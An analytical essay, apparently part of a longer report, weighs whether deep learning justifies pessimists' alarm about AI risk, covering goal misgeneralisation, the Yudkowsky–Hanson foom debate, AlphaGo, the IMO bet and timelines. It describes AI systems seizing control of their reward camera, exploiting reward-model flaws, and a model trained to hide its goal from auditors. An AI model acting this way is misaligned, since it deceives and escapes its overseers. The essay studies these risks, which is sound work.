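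Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied how goals depend on an agent's whole training history. They trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in small mazes, most of them on one target for 3 million steps and then on another. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, often ones it had never pursued, and recorded which it reached first, running each of 276 pairings 100 times. Training had not required the agents to have consistent preferences between objects. But when Brown and Young gave each object a single score, they could use the scores to predict the favoured object in held-back pairings with 89.73% accuracy.

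An agent's first target still influenced its choices after the second stage of training, and reversing the order of the targets could change its final preferences considerably. So the agents acquired fairly coherent goals that nobody had chosen, which is what pessimists fear. But Brown and Young could also use a simple model with a few variables to predict much of the behaviour from the training history, which is evidence against the claim that learned goals are impossible to predict. The agents were tiny networks in mazes eight squares wide, and nobody knows whether either result holds for a system that can reason about its own training.

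### Pointing at things in the world

Yudkowsky makes the general claim in *AGI Ruin*, his essay for MIRI, that training hard on an exact loss function does not create an internal copy of that function that the system keeps pursuing in new surroundings. The CoinRun agent learned something else even though its reward was exact, so the experiment gives his claim limited support.

He also argues that nobody knows how to make a trained system care about particular things in the world rather than its own inputs and rewards. For example, a company might want an AI to fill a vault with diamonds and reward it according to what a camera records. A full vault earns a high reward, but so does a good photograph of one held in front of the lens. A weak system may never discover this trick, but for a very capable one, the surest way to a high score might be to take control of the camera and keep people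 away from it. Human ratings have the same weakness, because a system can earn a good rating by fooling the rater.

In a 2022 post on other researchers' plans, Soares uses diamond as a test because it is easy to define: carbon atoms bonded in a particular lattice. He thinks people have "basically no idea" how to build an AGI that would reliably make as much diamond as possible. Developers could train a system until it was good at making diamond in many settings, but he expects it would pursue other aims once its abilities grew sharply.

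Deep learning did not create this difficulty, which Soares and Fallenstein had described for designed agents in 2014. A programmer can write a goal about diamonds in terms of atoms, but the AI may come to model the world with a version of quantum physics that contains no simple objects matching the programmer's "atoms". Somebody then has to work out where the diamonds are in the new model. Soares and Fallenstein also warned that an agent rewarded for its observations would probably seize control of those observations. The older design had a place for the definition of diamond, but nobody had a definition that would keep its meaning as the AI learned.

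Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who puts the chance of doom at around 5%, thinks such tests are misleading. In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023), he discusses the similar challenge of getting an AI to copy a strawberry down to the cells without wrecking the world. He argues that deep learning instils a tendency roughly in proportion to the data that demonstrate it, and that there are a great many examples of people acting on human values but practically none of people duplicating strawberries. He also would not want a technique that worked equally well for every goal, since someone could use it to build an AI obsessed with paperclips.

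This is a good reason to expect that decent behaviour is easier to train than diamond-making. It does not settle what happens when the decent behaviour is not the one that earns a high score, which is the case Soares has in mind.

### Finding the goal afterwards

Even if training produces no written statement of the goal, people might still recover it from the finished system. Two studies from 2025 tried to do this with language models, using very different methods.

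Mazeika and colleagues, in *Utility Engineering* (2025), gave models pairs of outcomes described in words and made them say which they preferred. They drew on a list of about 500 outcomes and asked each question in both orders. They then fitted a utility to every outcome, treating it as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², so that the probability of preferring *x* to *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ*ₓ* − μ*ᵧ*) / √(σ*ₓ*² + σ*ᵧ*²)),

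where Φ turns the size of the gap into a probability between 0 and 1. If a model's answers were random or went round in circles, no set of utilities would fit them well. The fit improved as models became more capable, and in the largest models fewer than 1% of the preferences they checked went round in circles. Linear probes could also read the utilities, to some extent, from the models' internal activity.

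Some of the recovered preferences were alarming. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in 2024, behaved as though one life in Japan were worth about ten in the United States, which no developer would have written into a utility function. This suggests that a language model can acquire something like values without anyone choosing them, and that people can at least partly discover those values.

How much the result implies depends on whether forced choices reveal real preferences. A model with no real opinion still has to name one outcome, and a slight but steady leaning will look like a preference. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested leading models with survey-style questions about values and found that the answers varied widely depending on how the questions were presented. The fitted utilities also differ in kind from U in the factory program. That program computes U and acts on the result,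 so an engineer who edits U changes what it does. The fitted utilities summarise a model's answers to a questionnaire, and the model may act on something else when it has a task to do.

In Anthropic's study, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues planted a goal in a model by training it to exploit flaws in the reward model, the program that scores answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 quirks of reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores if they include chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these quirks. The model also exploited the other five, so it had apparently learned a general aim and not just a list of habits. Finally, they trained it not to admit to the aim.

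Four teams had three days to find the model's hidden aim. The three with access to its weights and training data succeeded, using sparse autoencoders, searches of the data and cleverly designed conversations. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, failed.

This is the best evidence so far that investigators can find a hidden goal in a trained network even when no component is labelled as the goal. It also suggests that outsiders who can only converse with a model would struggle to do so. But the winners could search training data that contained the invented documents, and a goal that arose by accident would leave no such description. They were also examining a model far less capable than the systems the pessimists worry about. Investigators can clearly find an unwritten goal in a present model, but a superintelligence might notice the audit and prepare for it.

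### Would a written goal have helped?

Critics can reply that deep learning took away very little, because nobody knew how to write a safe utility function anyway. The pessimists' own writings support this. Soares and Fallenstein called it "implausible if not impossible" to write out an operator's full intentions, even for simple tasks. In the MIRI essay, Yudkowsky reports that the group tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that would let people shut it down. He also thinks building an AI that wants exactly what humanity would want on reflection is far out of reach for a first attempt. If people had a 5% chance of finding a safe function in time, perfect proofs about the rest of the machine would have given them at most a 5% chance of success by that route.

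The pessimists' best answer is that they never planned to write the whole function by hand. The 2014 agenda proposed that an agent should learn values from examples, much as a program learns to recognise cats. It also warned that an agent shown many happy people labelled "good" might conclude that it should build simple animatronics with happy faces. The agenda therefore called for a system that would notice when its examples left the goal unclear, and ask which goal was meant. Designed this way, the CoinRun agent would have asked whether it was supposed to find the coin or the wall.

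But this idea does not require the older architecture. The 2023 repetition of *CoinRun* tested a network with an added method for extending its concepts to new situations. The network kept learning in the levels with moved coins, without any information about reward, and in at least one situation where the standard agent got stuck, it went back for the coin. On balance, deep learning took away the pessimists' research programme and the hope attached to it, but not a working safeguard. That justifies some extra alarm in anyone who thought the programme would probably have succeeded, though MIRI's researchers were never very confident that it would.

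### Explicit maximisers and loose habits

A written goal might even have been worse. The repaired factory program spares the river, but it would still poison the air, because U has no term for air. A machine that searches for the highest possible total will exploit every omission it can find. People don't behave this way, and language models mostly don't either.

In *Another argument against utility-centric alignment paradigms*, an essayist argues that many very high estimates of doom date from a time when people could hardly imagine a general intelligence that was not a maximiser, and that they should now come down. The essayist was responding to *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom imagined that a programmer using advanced AI would specify a formal criterion of success, and that the AI would then search for anything that met it, including turning the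 planet into paperclips. By the time of the essay, programmers could describe what they wanted in ordinary English, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet usually understood what they meant. The essayist allows that present systems might contain hidden goals that will become dangerous later.

Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who run the AI company Mechanize, add in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) that the misbehaviour of current models looks human. They review the cases that Yudkowsky and Soares offer as signs of alien drives, including blackmail, cheating on programming tasks, flattery and antisemitic outbursts, all of which are familiar human vices. This is reasonable evidence that models pick up human habits from human text, although a very powerful system with human vices would hardly be safe.

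The pessimists agree that a maximiser with the wrong function would be deadly, but they deny that a system without a written goal will stay only loosely goal-directed. In the MIRI essay, Yudkowsky argues that failed predictions correct a system's mistaken beliefs and bad planning, but nothing corrects a goal that merely happened to fit the training cases. He therefore expects that as training makes a system more competent, it will get better at planning for whatever goal it has. The finding that larger models have more consistent preferences fits this expectation, but consistent preferences do not amount to ruthless pursuit. A person can always prefer tea to coffee without pursuing tea at the expense of everything else.

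This therefore counts in deep learning's favour, at least for systems like today's. It would stop counting if training for long, difficult tasks turned loose habits into single-minded planning. The studies described here do not test whether this happens.

### Evolution and gradient descent

Much of the pessimists' confidence that training will produce the wrong goals comes from an analogy with evolution, which selected humans for reproduction but produced people who use contraception. Barnett and colleagues argue that the analogy fails because gradient descent has much finer control. Evolution could alter only the genome, which holds very little information compared with a brain and nothing of what a person learns in life. Gradient descent adjusts every weight in the network directly. They think it is more like learning within a single brain, and that such learning is predictable. For example,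 a child raised in a culture where everyone regards lending at interest as immoral will very probably grow up to agree.

Pope had made a similar argument about evolution in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not have rewarded them for valuing it. It could only build in rewards for things like sugar and fat. Modern people then ate ice cream, found it rewarding, and came to want more. By contrast, an AI trained on human writing will have a concept of human values from early on, and its developers can avoid rewarding the equivalent of ice cream. Pope admits this is not easy, since developers often use learned reward functions whose exact shape they do not know.

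Yudkowsky had anticipated the point about fine control. He replies in the MIRI essay that evolution is the only known case of an outer optimisation process producing a general intelligence, and that humans diverged from what evolution optimised for only late in their development as a general intelligence, when many new technologies arrived in one burst. He thinks a critic who sets this case aside should offer something equally relevant in its place. This reply is weak on its own, because a single case provides little evidence about a process that differs from it in the respect under dispute.

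Soares has a better reply to the critics, who assume that each training step that makes a system more capable also brings its goal a little closer to what its developers want. Humans get most of their modern abilities from culture and textbooks, and hardly any from recent genetic changes. If an AI likewise gains most of its power by reasoning, taking notes and building tools, then gradient descent will not be adjusting its goal while its abilities grow. This argument depends on how much future systems learn outside training.

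CoinRun shows a further gap in the argument from fine control. Gradient descent set every weight in that network, and the agent still learned to run to the wall. Nothing in the training levels favoured the coin over the wall, so finer control could not have helped. Once 2% of the levels did favour the coin, gradient descent trained the agent to pursue it much more reliably.

The evolution analogy is therefore a poor guide to how well gradient descent can instil a goal when the training data clearly distinguish that goal from the alternatives. Pope and Barnett and colleagues have the stronger argument on this point. The remaining dispute is whether developers can supply such data for the situations that matter most. A system that behaves well because it cares about people and one that behaves well because it expects to be caught if it misbehaves will act differently when they have a real chance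 to take control, and developers cannot safely include such chances in the training data.

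## Powerful systems from simple methods and more computing power

The pessimists' third reason for alarm is that building capable systems required so little understanding. In 2008 Yudkowsky thought AGI would come from a few deep insights into how minds work, and that computing power would matter much less. Deep learning has since produced strong and fairly general systems from designs that can be described in a few pages. He considers this bad news, and usually explains why by comparing it with what he and Robin Hanson predicted in their debate.

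### What Yudkowsky and Hanson expected in 2008

The two men argued about an event they called "foom". Yudkowsky meant a jump in one AI's abilities, over weeks or hours, that would leave it far smarter than anything else. He expected the jump to come from recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own design and so becomes better at improving it further.

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, which compares the debaters' predictions with what happened over the following fifteen years or so, collects passages in which Yudkowsky estimated that about ten more insights were needed, perhaps only one or two of them important. He guessed that a mind about as smart as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or even from 1996. On that view, a small team with the right idea could overtake the rest of the world from a basement.

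Hanson replied by imagining a company called UberTool, in posts reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). UberTool plans to improve its own tools in secret, use those to build still better ones, and emerge only when it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart wanted tools that would help people build better tools, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team broke up. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community, and that leaks and shared standards let competitors copy whoever is ahead.

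Yudkowsky answered that the important difference was how quickly a competitor's output feeds back into its own design. He thought this explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. Hanson agreed that machine intelligence could make the whole economy grow much faster, but expected the growth to come from many firms improving many specialised parts.

### From AlphaGo to AlphaGo Zero

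The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol in 2016 had two neural networks, one that suggested promising moves and one that estimated who was winning. The move network was first trained to copy human experts. During play, a search procedure looked ahead along the suggested moves and evaluated the resulting positions partly by playing fast, rough games from them to the end.

In October 2017 DeepMind announced a successor that did without the human games, the hand-designed descriptions of the board, the second network and the fast play-outs (Silver and Hassabis, 2017, *AlphaGo Zero*). It used the rules of Go, one network and a simpler search.

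Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how the program learned from its own games. For each position *s*, the network produces a probability for every move, **p**, and an estimate *v* of who will win. The search uses these to explore 1,600 lines of play and returns a new set of move probabilities, **π**, which is usually much better than **p**. The program picks a move from **π**, continues to the end of the game and records the winner as *z*, either +1 or −1. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights *w* to reduce

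loss = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p* + *c*‖*w*‖².

The first term penalises bad predictions of the winner, the middle one pulls the network's move probabilities towards the search's, and the last keeps the weights small. A better network makes the search stronger, which gives the network better moves to learn from.

AlphaGo Zero began with random moves. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, which DeepMind had trained over several months. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat that version 100 games to 0, using 4 of Google's specialised chips while its opponent used 48. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days on 29 million games. This network won 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, a version that had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals.

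Silver and colleagues also trained the same kind of network on human games, to see how much the human examples helped. That network was better at predicting experts' moves, but the self-taught player was beating it within a day of training.

DeepMind could finish in three days only by playing a great many games at once. A move took about 0.4 seconds, so if a game lasted roughly 200 moves, one machine would have needed about twelve years to play the 4.9 million games. The network also depended heavily on the search. Without lookahead, the final network had a rating of 3,055, slightly below the first published AlphaGo, while the full program reached 5,185. People had designed that search, and it needed a perfect simulator, which Go's rules provide but most real tasks do not.

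Still, the method could be generalized to other games. Two months later, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) described AlphaZero, a fully generic version that played chess, shogi and Go.

### Two readings of the Go results

Yudkowsky claimed AlphaGo's wins as support for his side of the debate before its match against Lee Sedol had ended. In *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (2016), he argued that one company with a big insight had jumped far ahead of everyone else without trading components with other makers of Go programs. He also wrote that the period when AIs were about as good as the best human players had been "a week in late January". After AlphaGo made some plainly bad moves and lost the fourth game, he added a note saying that the loss partly invalidated what he had written, and that the stage at which a machine is superhuman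 but still beatable might be wider than he had thought.

AlphaGo Zero made Yudkowsky more confident. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, he pointed out that DeepMind had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and that the program had improved. He understood Hanson to be arguing that such knowledge would prevent rapid gains. Go programs had also gone from never seriously threatening a professional to far beyond human level in about two years, without any recursive self-improvement. Yudkowsky admitted that he would not have predicted AlphaGo, and wrote that he had lost money betting against the speed of its gains because "reality held a more extreme position than I did".

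Hanson replied that computer science has always had simple, general tools that beat people at narrow tasks, such as sorting a list or fitting a line to data, and that AlphaGo Zero was one more. He had claimed that doing most of the work in an economy would take complicated combinations of such tools, not that people had already found them all. He thought the best evidence about that was the complexity of systems that already have broad abilities, chiefly the human brain.

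This is mostly right as a comment on Go alone, since a board game shows little about running a business. But DeepMind's new tool had replaced a complicated combination of older tools and outperformed it, which is some evidence that combinations matter less than Hanson thought. Three years later, GPT-3 was stronger evidence against his view, because one network could attempt so many tasks.

### Capability without understanding

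In the September 2021 *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, Yudkowsky said he found it "very unpleasantly surprising" how little architectural complexity systems needed to start generalising, and how fast they improved with more computing power.

A toy model shows why he might find this unpleasant. Suppose a system's capability equals its makers' insight multiplied by their computing power, systems become dangerous at a capability of 1,000, and making such a system safe takes an insight of 50. If nobody can get more than 20 units of computing power, nobody can build a dangerous system until their insight reaches 50, and by then they know how to make it safe. If somebody can buy 500 units, they can build a dangerous system with an insight of only 2, far short of the 50 they need to make it safe.

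The model assumes that the same insight serves both purposes, which is doubtful. Engineers could know exactly how a planner works and still not know how to write a safe utility function for it. The surprise should therefore cause great alarm only in someone who expected a theory of intelligence to supply much of a theory of alignment.

In the same chat, Yudkowsky said he expected somebody to build an AGI that gets stronger when given more computing power. For a long time, nobody would be able to align it well enough to give it much more computing power without killing everyone. Other groups would steal the program or work it out for themselves within months, and sooner or later one of them would do so anyway.

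He used an example from arithmetic to explain why alignment might fail as the system grew. If developers trained a young AGI to expect that 2 + 2 = 5 in certain contexts, then scaled it up without further training, he predicted that its general grasp of numbers would override that training. He expected the same of a system trained not to manipulate people, because its general ability to search for effective plans would lead it back to manipulation in a form its trainers could not recognise. One invitee objected that any system good enough to be useful would need deeper corrections than this, and that warning signs would appear earlier.

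The arithmetic example is weaker than it looks. A system that reasons better would recognize "2 + 2 = 5" as an error because it contradicts other things the system has learned, but an aversion to manipulating people doesn't contradict any fact. The aversion makes some plans less effective, but whether a more capable system would discard it for that reason depends on the system's goals, which are the point in dispute.

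The need for computing power is also partly good news, because large clusters of chips are expensive and hard to hide. If a human-level mind could run on a desktop from 1996, no government could hope to find everyone who might build one. Yudkowsky has since called for an international ban on the largest clusters. The need for so much hardware should offset some of the added worry that comes from learning how little insight capability takes.

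### A slower path, and GPT-3

Yudkowsky conceded in the same answer that if developers can scale a system up to human level or a little beyond, they can get there without recursive self-improvement, which he had once thought necessary for fast gains. This made it more plausible to him that AI would stay at "interesting not-superintelligent levels" for a while before any runaway improvement began. He added that it wasn't clear this would help.

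It would probably help if the systems of that period resembled the dangerous ones that followed, because researchers could practise on them and learn from their mistakes. Yudkowsky expects the lessons to stop applying once systems are much smarter, so he values the extra time less than most people do. But the extra time is still evidence against the abrupt jump he argued for in 2008.

He was less perceptive about language models, from which the most general AI systems so far have developed. He told the invitee who thought GPT harmless at any size that AlphaZero and its successor MuZero get better with more computing power, while GPT-3 "doesn't scale", so he expected AGI to look more like MuZero. He may have meant only that a finished GPT-3 could not use extra computing to think longer about a question, as AlphaZero can by searching deeper. That described GPT-3 reasonably well but did not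 predict how language models would develop. OpenAI's larger GPT-4 was much more capable, and developers later trained language models to reason at length before they answer.

### Scoring the debate

When Yudkowsky says reality was more extreme than he was, he is placing views on a single line, with Hanson's towards one end and his own towards the other. Some critics think deep learning does not fit on that line because it contradicted both men in different ways. The page-by-page comparison largely supports these critics. It assesses each disagreement by whose followers would have been more surprised by later history.

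| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Verdict in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a huge hand-built database of facts, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Will AI come before computer copies of human brains? | Yes | Probably not | Yudkowsky, by a little |
| Can AIs easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes | Hanson |
| Will one project's improvements help others? | Not much | Yes | Hanson |
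| Do algorithms matter far more than computing power? | Yes | No | Hanson |
| Can a good design do without human knowledge? | Mostly | No | Leans to Hanson, but hard to call |
| Will a handful of big insights be enough? | Yes | No | Depends on the interpretation |

Overall, the comparison puts Hanson slightly ahead. Its main evidence on computing power is AlexNet, the Toronto network that won the 2012 image contest. AlexNet succeeded in large part because its makers ran a familiar kind of network on graphics chips, which let them make it far bigger. Over the next eight years, the amount of computing developers used for large training runs doubled about every six months.

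Readers disputed several verdicts. One argued that Yudkowsky should win on whether AI systems would share what they know, because developers mostly train each system from scratch and two language models have hardly any way to exchange knowledge. Another gave a division of credit that seems about right, in which Yudkowsky foresaw short timelines and very general designs, and Hanson foresaw the importance of computing power, enormous investment and large projects that sell their products to the world.

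Yudkowsky's best claim is about general designs, but he may have made it less clearly than he remembers. He has said he argued in the debate that humans design cars without a special brain region for it. He has also said that GPT-3 went even further in this direction. The comparison's author searched the book for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and could not find the argument. Yudkowsky did predict in the book that a human-level AI would work across many domains, but that is a separate question from whether its design would be simple.

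The questions Hanson won matter a good deal for what kind of catastrophe to expect. If progress needs expensive hardware and spreads quickly between projects, one AI in a basement is unlikely to leave everyone else behind. By 2021 Yudkowsky was so worried about results spreading that he wanted companies to stop publishing them. In 2008 he had claimed that AIs of different designs would find it hard to trade improvements, which is compatible with people copying a whole program. But he had earlier warned about a single project getting too far ahead for others to catch up, and he was now warning about many projects that nobody could restrain.

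### Paul Christiano on AlphaGo

According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the economist Hanson's ideas lost some relevance because he had expected the first AIs to be uploaded human brains, and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, later took up the case for gradual progress. Christiano takes the danger of misaligned AI seriously but disagrees with Yudkowsky about whether it will arrive in a sudden leap.

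Christiano told Yudkowsky in September 2021 that AlphaGo was no great surprise. Go programs had improved steadily since about 1980, and by 2012 they were as good as strong amateurs. The first AlphaGo was not far above that trend once he allowed for its extra hardware, and DeepMind had put much more effort into it than anyone had put into a Go program before. He thinks big jumps happen where few people have been trying, as in Go. He expects them to become rarer as a technology attracts more investment, and he expects heavy investment in anything close to AGI.

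Christiano found AlphaGo Zero harder to explain. Go programs had been gaining around 200 rating points a year, and AlphaGo Zero was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken 16 years instead of 5, which put AlphaGo Zero 11 years ahead of schedule. Some of the gain came from hardware, and self-play tends to exaggerate differences in rating. Christiano first estimated that it was 5 years ahead of schedule, then raised his estimate to between 7 and 9, and settled on about 10.

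Yudkowsky suspected that his opponents had found a smooth curve only in hindsight, by choosing a convenient measure of strength. Christiano replied that his graph of Go progress dated from 2014. Yudkowsky's more substantial argument, recorded in Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, is that steady progress in techniques need not produce steady progress in results. A system with 19 of the 20 necessary insights may have far less than 95% of the final ability. AlphaGo contained little that was new compared with what it took from earlier work, yet it broke the trend.

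On balance, Go shows that a well-funded team can get about a decade ahead in a neglected field. Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about whether the same could happen in a crowded field, and the Go example cannot settle that.

### The Olympiad forecasts

To test their disagreement, Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for an event to which they would give different odds, and in November 2021 they settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for top school-age mathematicians. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano's statement of the terms, records that he gave an 8% chance that an AI would earn a gold medal at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025, and a 4% chance that one would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky put the chance of a gold medal at 16% or more.

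Christiano proposed to score the result in bits, where one bit is a factor of two in the odds. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit. If none did, Christiano would gain log₂(0.92 / 0.84), or about an eighth of a bit. Christiano also wrote in advance that a gold would raise his probability of a sudden takeoff from about 30% to 50% and make him expect powerful AI sooner.

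Just before the July 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* noted that no AI had yet reached a gold-level score. On 19 July OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had done so. *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* reports that the model worked under the contestants' rules, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Google also reached gold level.

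The terms were open to some dispute. Yudkowsky had spoken of the capability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano, in a clarification on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, wanted to count only an AI built before the contest. According to a later comment under the original post, the prediction market resolved to yes and Christiano confirmed the result.

Yudkowsky won, but the win is weak evidence for his theory of intelligence. He had given the event at least a 16% chance, so he too may have expected it not to happen. One commenter in 2022 believed that most people working in deep learning would have gone higher than 16%, and they hardly needed Yudkowsky's views to do so. Christiano had also warned beforehand that he was mostly testing his intuition about a field he had never worked in, where a jump was possible because there had been little previous investment.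 Another commenter thought observers should shift their trust in the two men by about 5%, not by a factor of two, and Christiano accepted that a factor of two was unreasonable.

How OpenAI got the result matters more to the pessimists' argument than who won. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei as saying that the company did not use a narrow method made for the task. If that is accurate, a general-purpose language model reached a standard that many people had expected only a specialised theorem prover to reach. This is the kind of generality Yudkowsky had found so unpleasant in 2021.

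## Shorter timelines and less time to prepare

Christiano had said before the Olympiad that a gold medal would make him expect powerful AI sooner. The pessimists' fourth reason for alarm is that deep learning has shortened "timelines", the field's term for estimates of when AGI or superintelligence will arrive, and left fewer years to work out alignment. It depends less than the other three on any theory of how minds work, because anyone who thinks AGI will be dangerous until somebody solves alignment has some cause to worry if AGI comes sooner.

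### How MIRI's dates moved

MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy*, published in April 2017, reports an early shift toward shorter timelines. On average, the research staff gave AGI before 2035 a "moderately higher" probability than they had a year or two before. They listed four pieces of evidence: more funding and talent in AI research, groups such as DeepMind and OpenAI openly aiming at AGI, such groups starting to look profitable, and AlphaGo. AlphaGo impressed the staff because they saw no large conceptual advance in it. Existing techniques had met surprisingly few obstacles in a very hard game, so the staff lowered their estimate of how many breakthroughs were still needed.

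This was a modest update. The researchers did not agree on a date, and their combined estimate still gave a medium-to-high probability of no AGI by 2035. MIRI published no figures, so outsiders cannot tell how much anyone's estimate changed. The update still led MIRI to put more effort into its relations with existing AI groups, because fewer new ones would have time to become important, and to keep some new research private for fear of hastening AGI, which "can leave less total time for alignment research".

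In a 2021 reply to a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, Soares put the chance of AGI by 2070 at around 85%. *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* opens with an excerpt from the reply. Soares thought AI had plausibly come further since 1970 than it still had to go. Fifteen years earlier, people had said AGI was far off because machines could not recognise images or play Go, and nearly all the obstacles they named had since been overcome. He admitted that the world might look much the same whether a technology was very close or still a little way off.

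Soares also said he tried to adjust his beliefs until AI progress surprised him by being fast about as often as by being slow, and he ended up expecting a lot of rapid progress. This is a fair rule, since someone who is always surprised in the same direction is making an avoidable mistake, and it can push a forecast later as easily as earlier. But a forecaster who relies on the news will count too many fast surprises, because a program that beats a champion gets reported and a project that fails to improve on last year's usually doesn't. The rule also covers only the speed of progress, so Soares still had to judge how much more progress AGI needed.

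By autumn 2023, MIRI's researchers expected AGI much sooner than they had before. In a poll of most of them, the median estimate was that AGI was nine years away, though one person said 52.

MIRI (2024) then changed its strategy, announcing in its April newsletter that public communication and policy were now its top priority, ahead of technical research. It had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to halt frontier AI development "for a very long time". MIRI (2024) later said its communications aimed to convince the major powers to shut down such development worldwide.

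GPT-4 had impressed some of the staff more than they expected, but they were also surprised by how seriously the public and politicians took warnings about extinction. The new strategy was therefore partly a response to good news. In the 2021 chat, Yudkowsky had doubted that public fear would gain more than a couple of years, and had asked what use the delay would be if everyone died at the end of it.

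### Hinton and Bengio

MIRI's staff already believed that AGI would probably be catastrophic, so critics may suspect that almost any news would have alarmed them. But Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had no long-held theory of doom, also became alarmed in 2023. They had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for their work on neural networks. Hinton has said that for most of his career he assumed more intelligent networks would be a good thing, according to Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*.

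Hinton told the New York Times that year that he had thought AI smarter than people was "30 to 50 years or even longer away" (WHDH). He told CBS News that he used to expect general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years and now expected it in 20 years or less (Futurism). He soon settled on 5 to 20 years (Analytics India Magazine). In April 2025 he said 4 to 19 years, with a good chance of 10 or less, and that AI had developed even faster than he had expected (PPC Land). In November 2026 he said 3 to 10 years, according to the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala (2026).

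These ranges have shrunk partly because time has passed. Five to 20 years from 2023 means 2028 to 2043, 4 to 19 years from 2025 means 2029 to 2044, and 3 to 10 years from 2026 means 2029 to 2036. Hinton's earliest date is now a year later than it was in 2023, and his latest is about seven years earlier. His big change of mind came all at once, when he saw what language models could do.

In August 2023, Bengio wrote in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that he had believed human-level AI was decades to centuries away, but now expected it in 5 to 20 years with 90% confidence. A month earlier, Bengio (2023) had told a US Senate committee that it could come within two decades, and possibly within a few years.

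When ChatGPT came out, he first looked for failures and found some. Within a month or two he was more impressed, and GPT-4 was then clearly better at deliberate reasoning. He had been trying for years to give neural networks that ability, and had argued in his papers that some ingredient was missing. Yet GPT-4 had probably improved only through more computing power, longer training and better data.

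Bengio had already read the argument for catastrophe in a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, which warns about machines whose goals differ from ours, and had followed its reasoning. But he thought the danger would matter only in the distant future, and he went on with his work. When his concern later rose sharply, the argument was the same, and the main change was that he expected the danger sooner.

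He also had other reasons. He realised that people could cheaply turn a harmless chatbot into a malicious one, or into an agent that acts on the internet. He was impressed by Hinton's point that computers can pass on what they learn far faster than people, whose speech carries about 39 bits a second. After reading more about AI safety, he concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

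Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that Hinton gave similar reasons at a conference in May 2023. He said that what one copy of a model learns can be shared with all the others, that a system that sets its own subgoals will quickly find that more control helps with its other goals, and that competition between companies and between countries makes a halt unlikely. MIRI had made the argument about subgoals for years, so Hinton accepted part of the pessimists' theory as well as shorter timelines.

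Hinton and Bengio's change of mind is good evidence that rapid progress in deep learning can alarm people who aren't committed pessimists, but it is much weaker evidence for the pessimists' level of alarm. Hinton puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within 30 years at 10% to 20%, Fortune (2026) reports, while Soares says at least 95%. Hinton and Bengio also didn't reach their views independently, since Bengio credits Hinton with one of his reasons. Both are prominent in this debate partly because they changed their minds. Many equally able researchers saw the same systems and didn't change theirs, and Bengio wrote his essay largely to ask why colleagues disagree so strongly.

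### A race between AGI and alignment

A simple model shows how less time can become more risk. Suppose AGI and a working alignment method arrive at independent random times, AGI after *A* years on average and the method after *S* years. Suppose also that the chance of either arriving in the next year, if it has not arrived yet, never changes. Mathematicians call this an exponential distribution. In any short period, the chance that AGI arrives is proportional to 1/*A*, and the chance that the method arrives is proportional to 1/*S*. The probability that AGI comes first is therefore

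P(AGI first) = (1/*A*) / (1/*A* + 1/*S*) = *S* / (*A* + *S*).

| Average years to AGI (*A*) | Average years to alignment (*S*) | Chance that AGI comes first |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 50% |
| 15 | 40 | 73% |
| 15 | 25 | 63% |
| 15 | 15 | 50% |
| 40 | 400 | 91% |
| 15 | 400 | 96% |

If the average wait is 40 years for both AGI and a solution to alignment, each is equally likely to come first. If progress in deep learning cuts the average wait for AGI to 15 years and alignment research goes no faster, the chance that AGI comes first rises to 40/55, or about 73%. Soares's 85% probability of AGI by 2070 corresponds to an average wait of about 26 years from 2021, which would give a 61% chance that AGI comes first.

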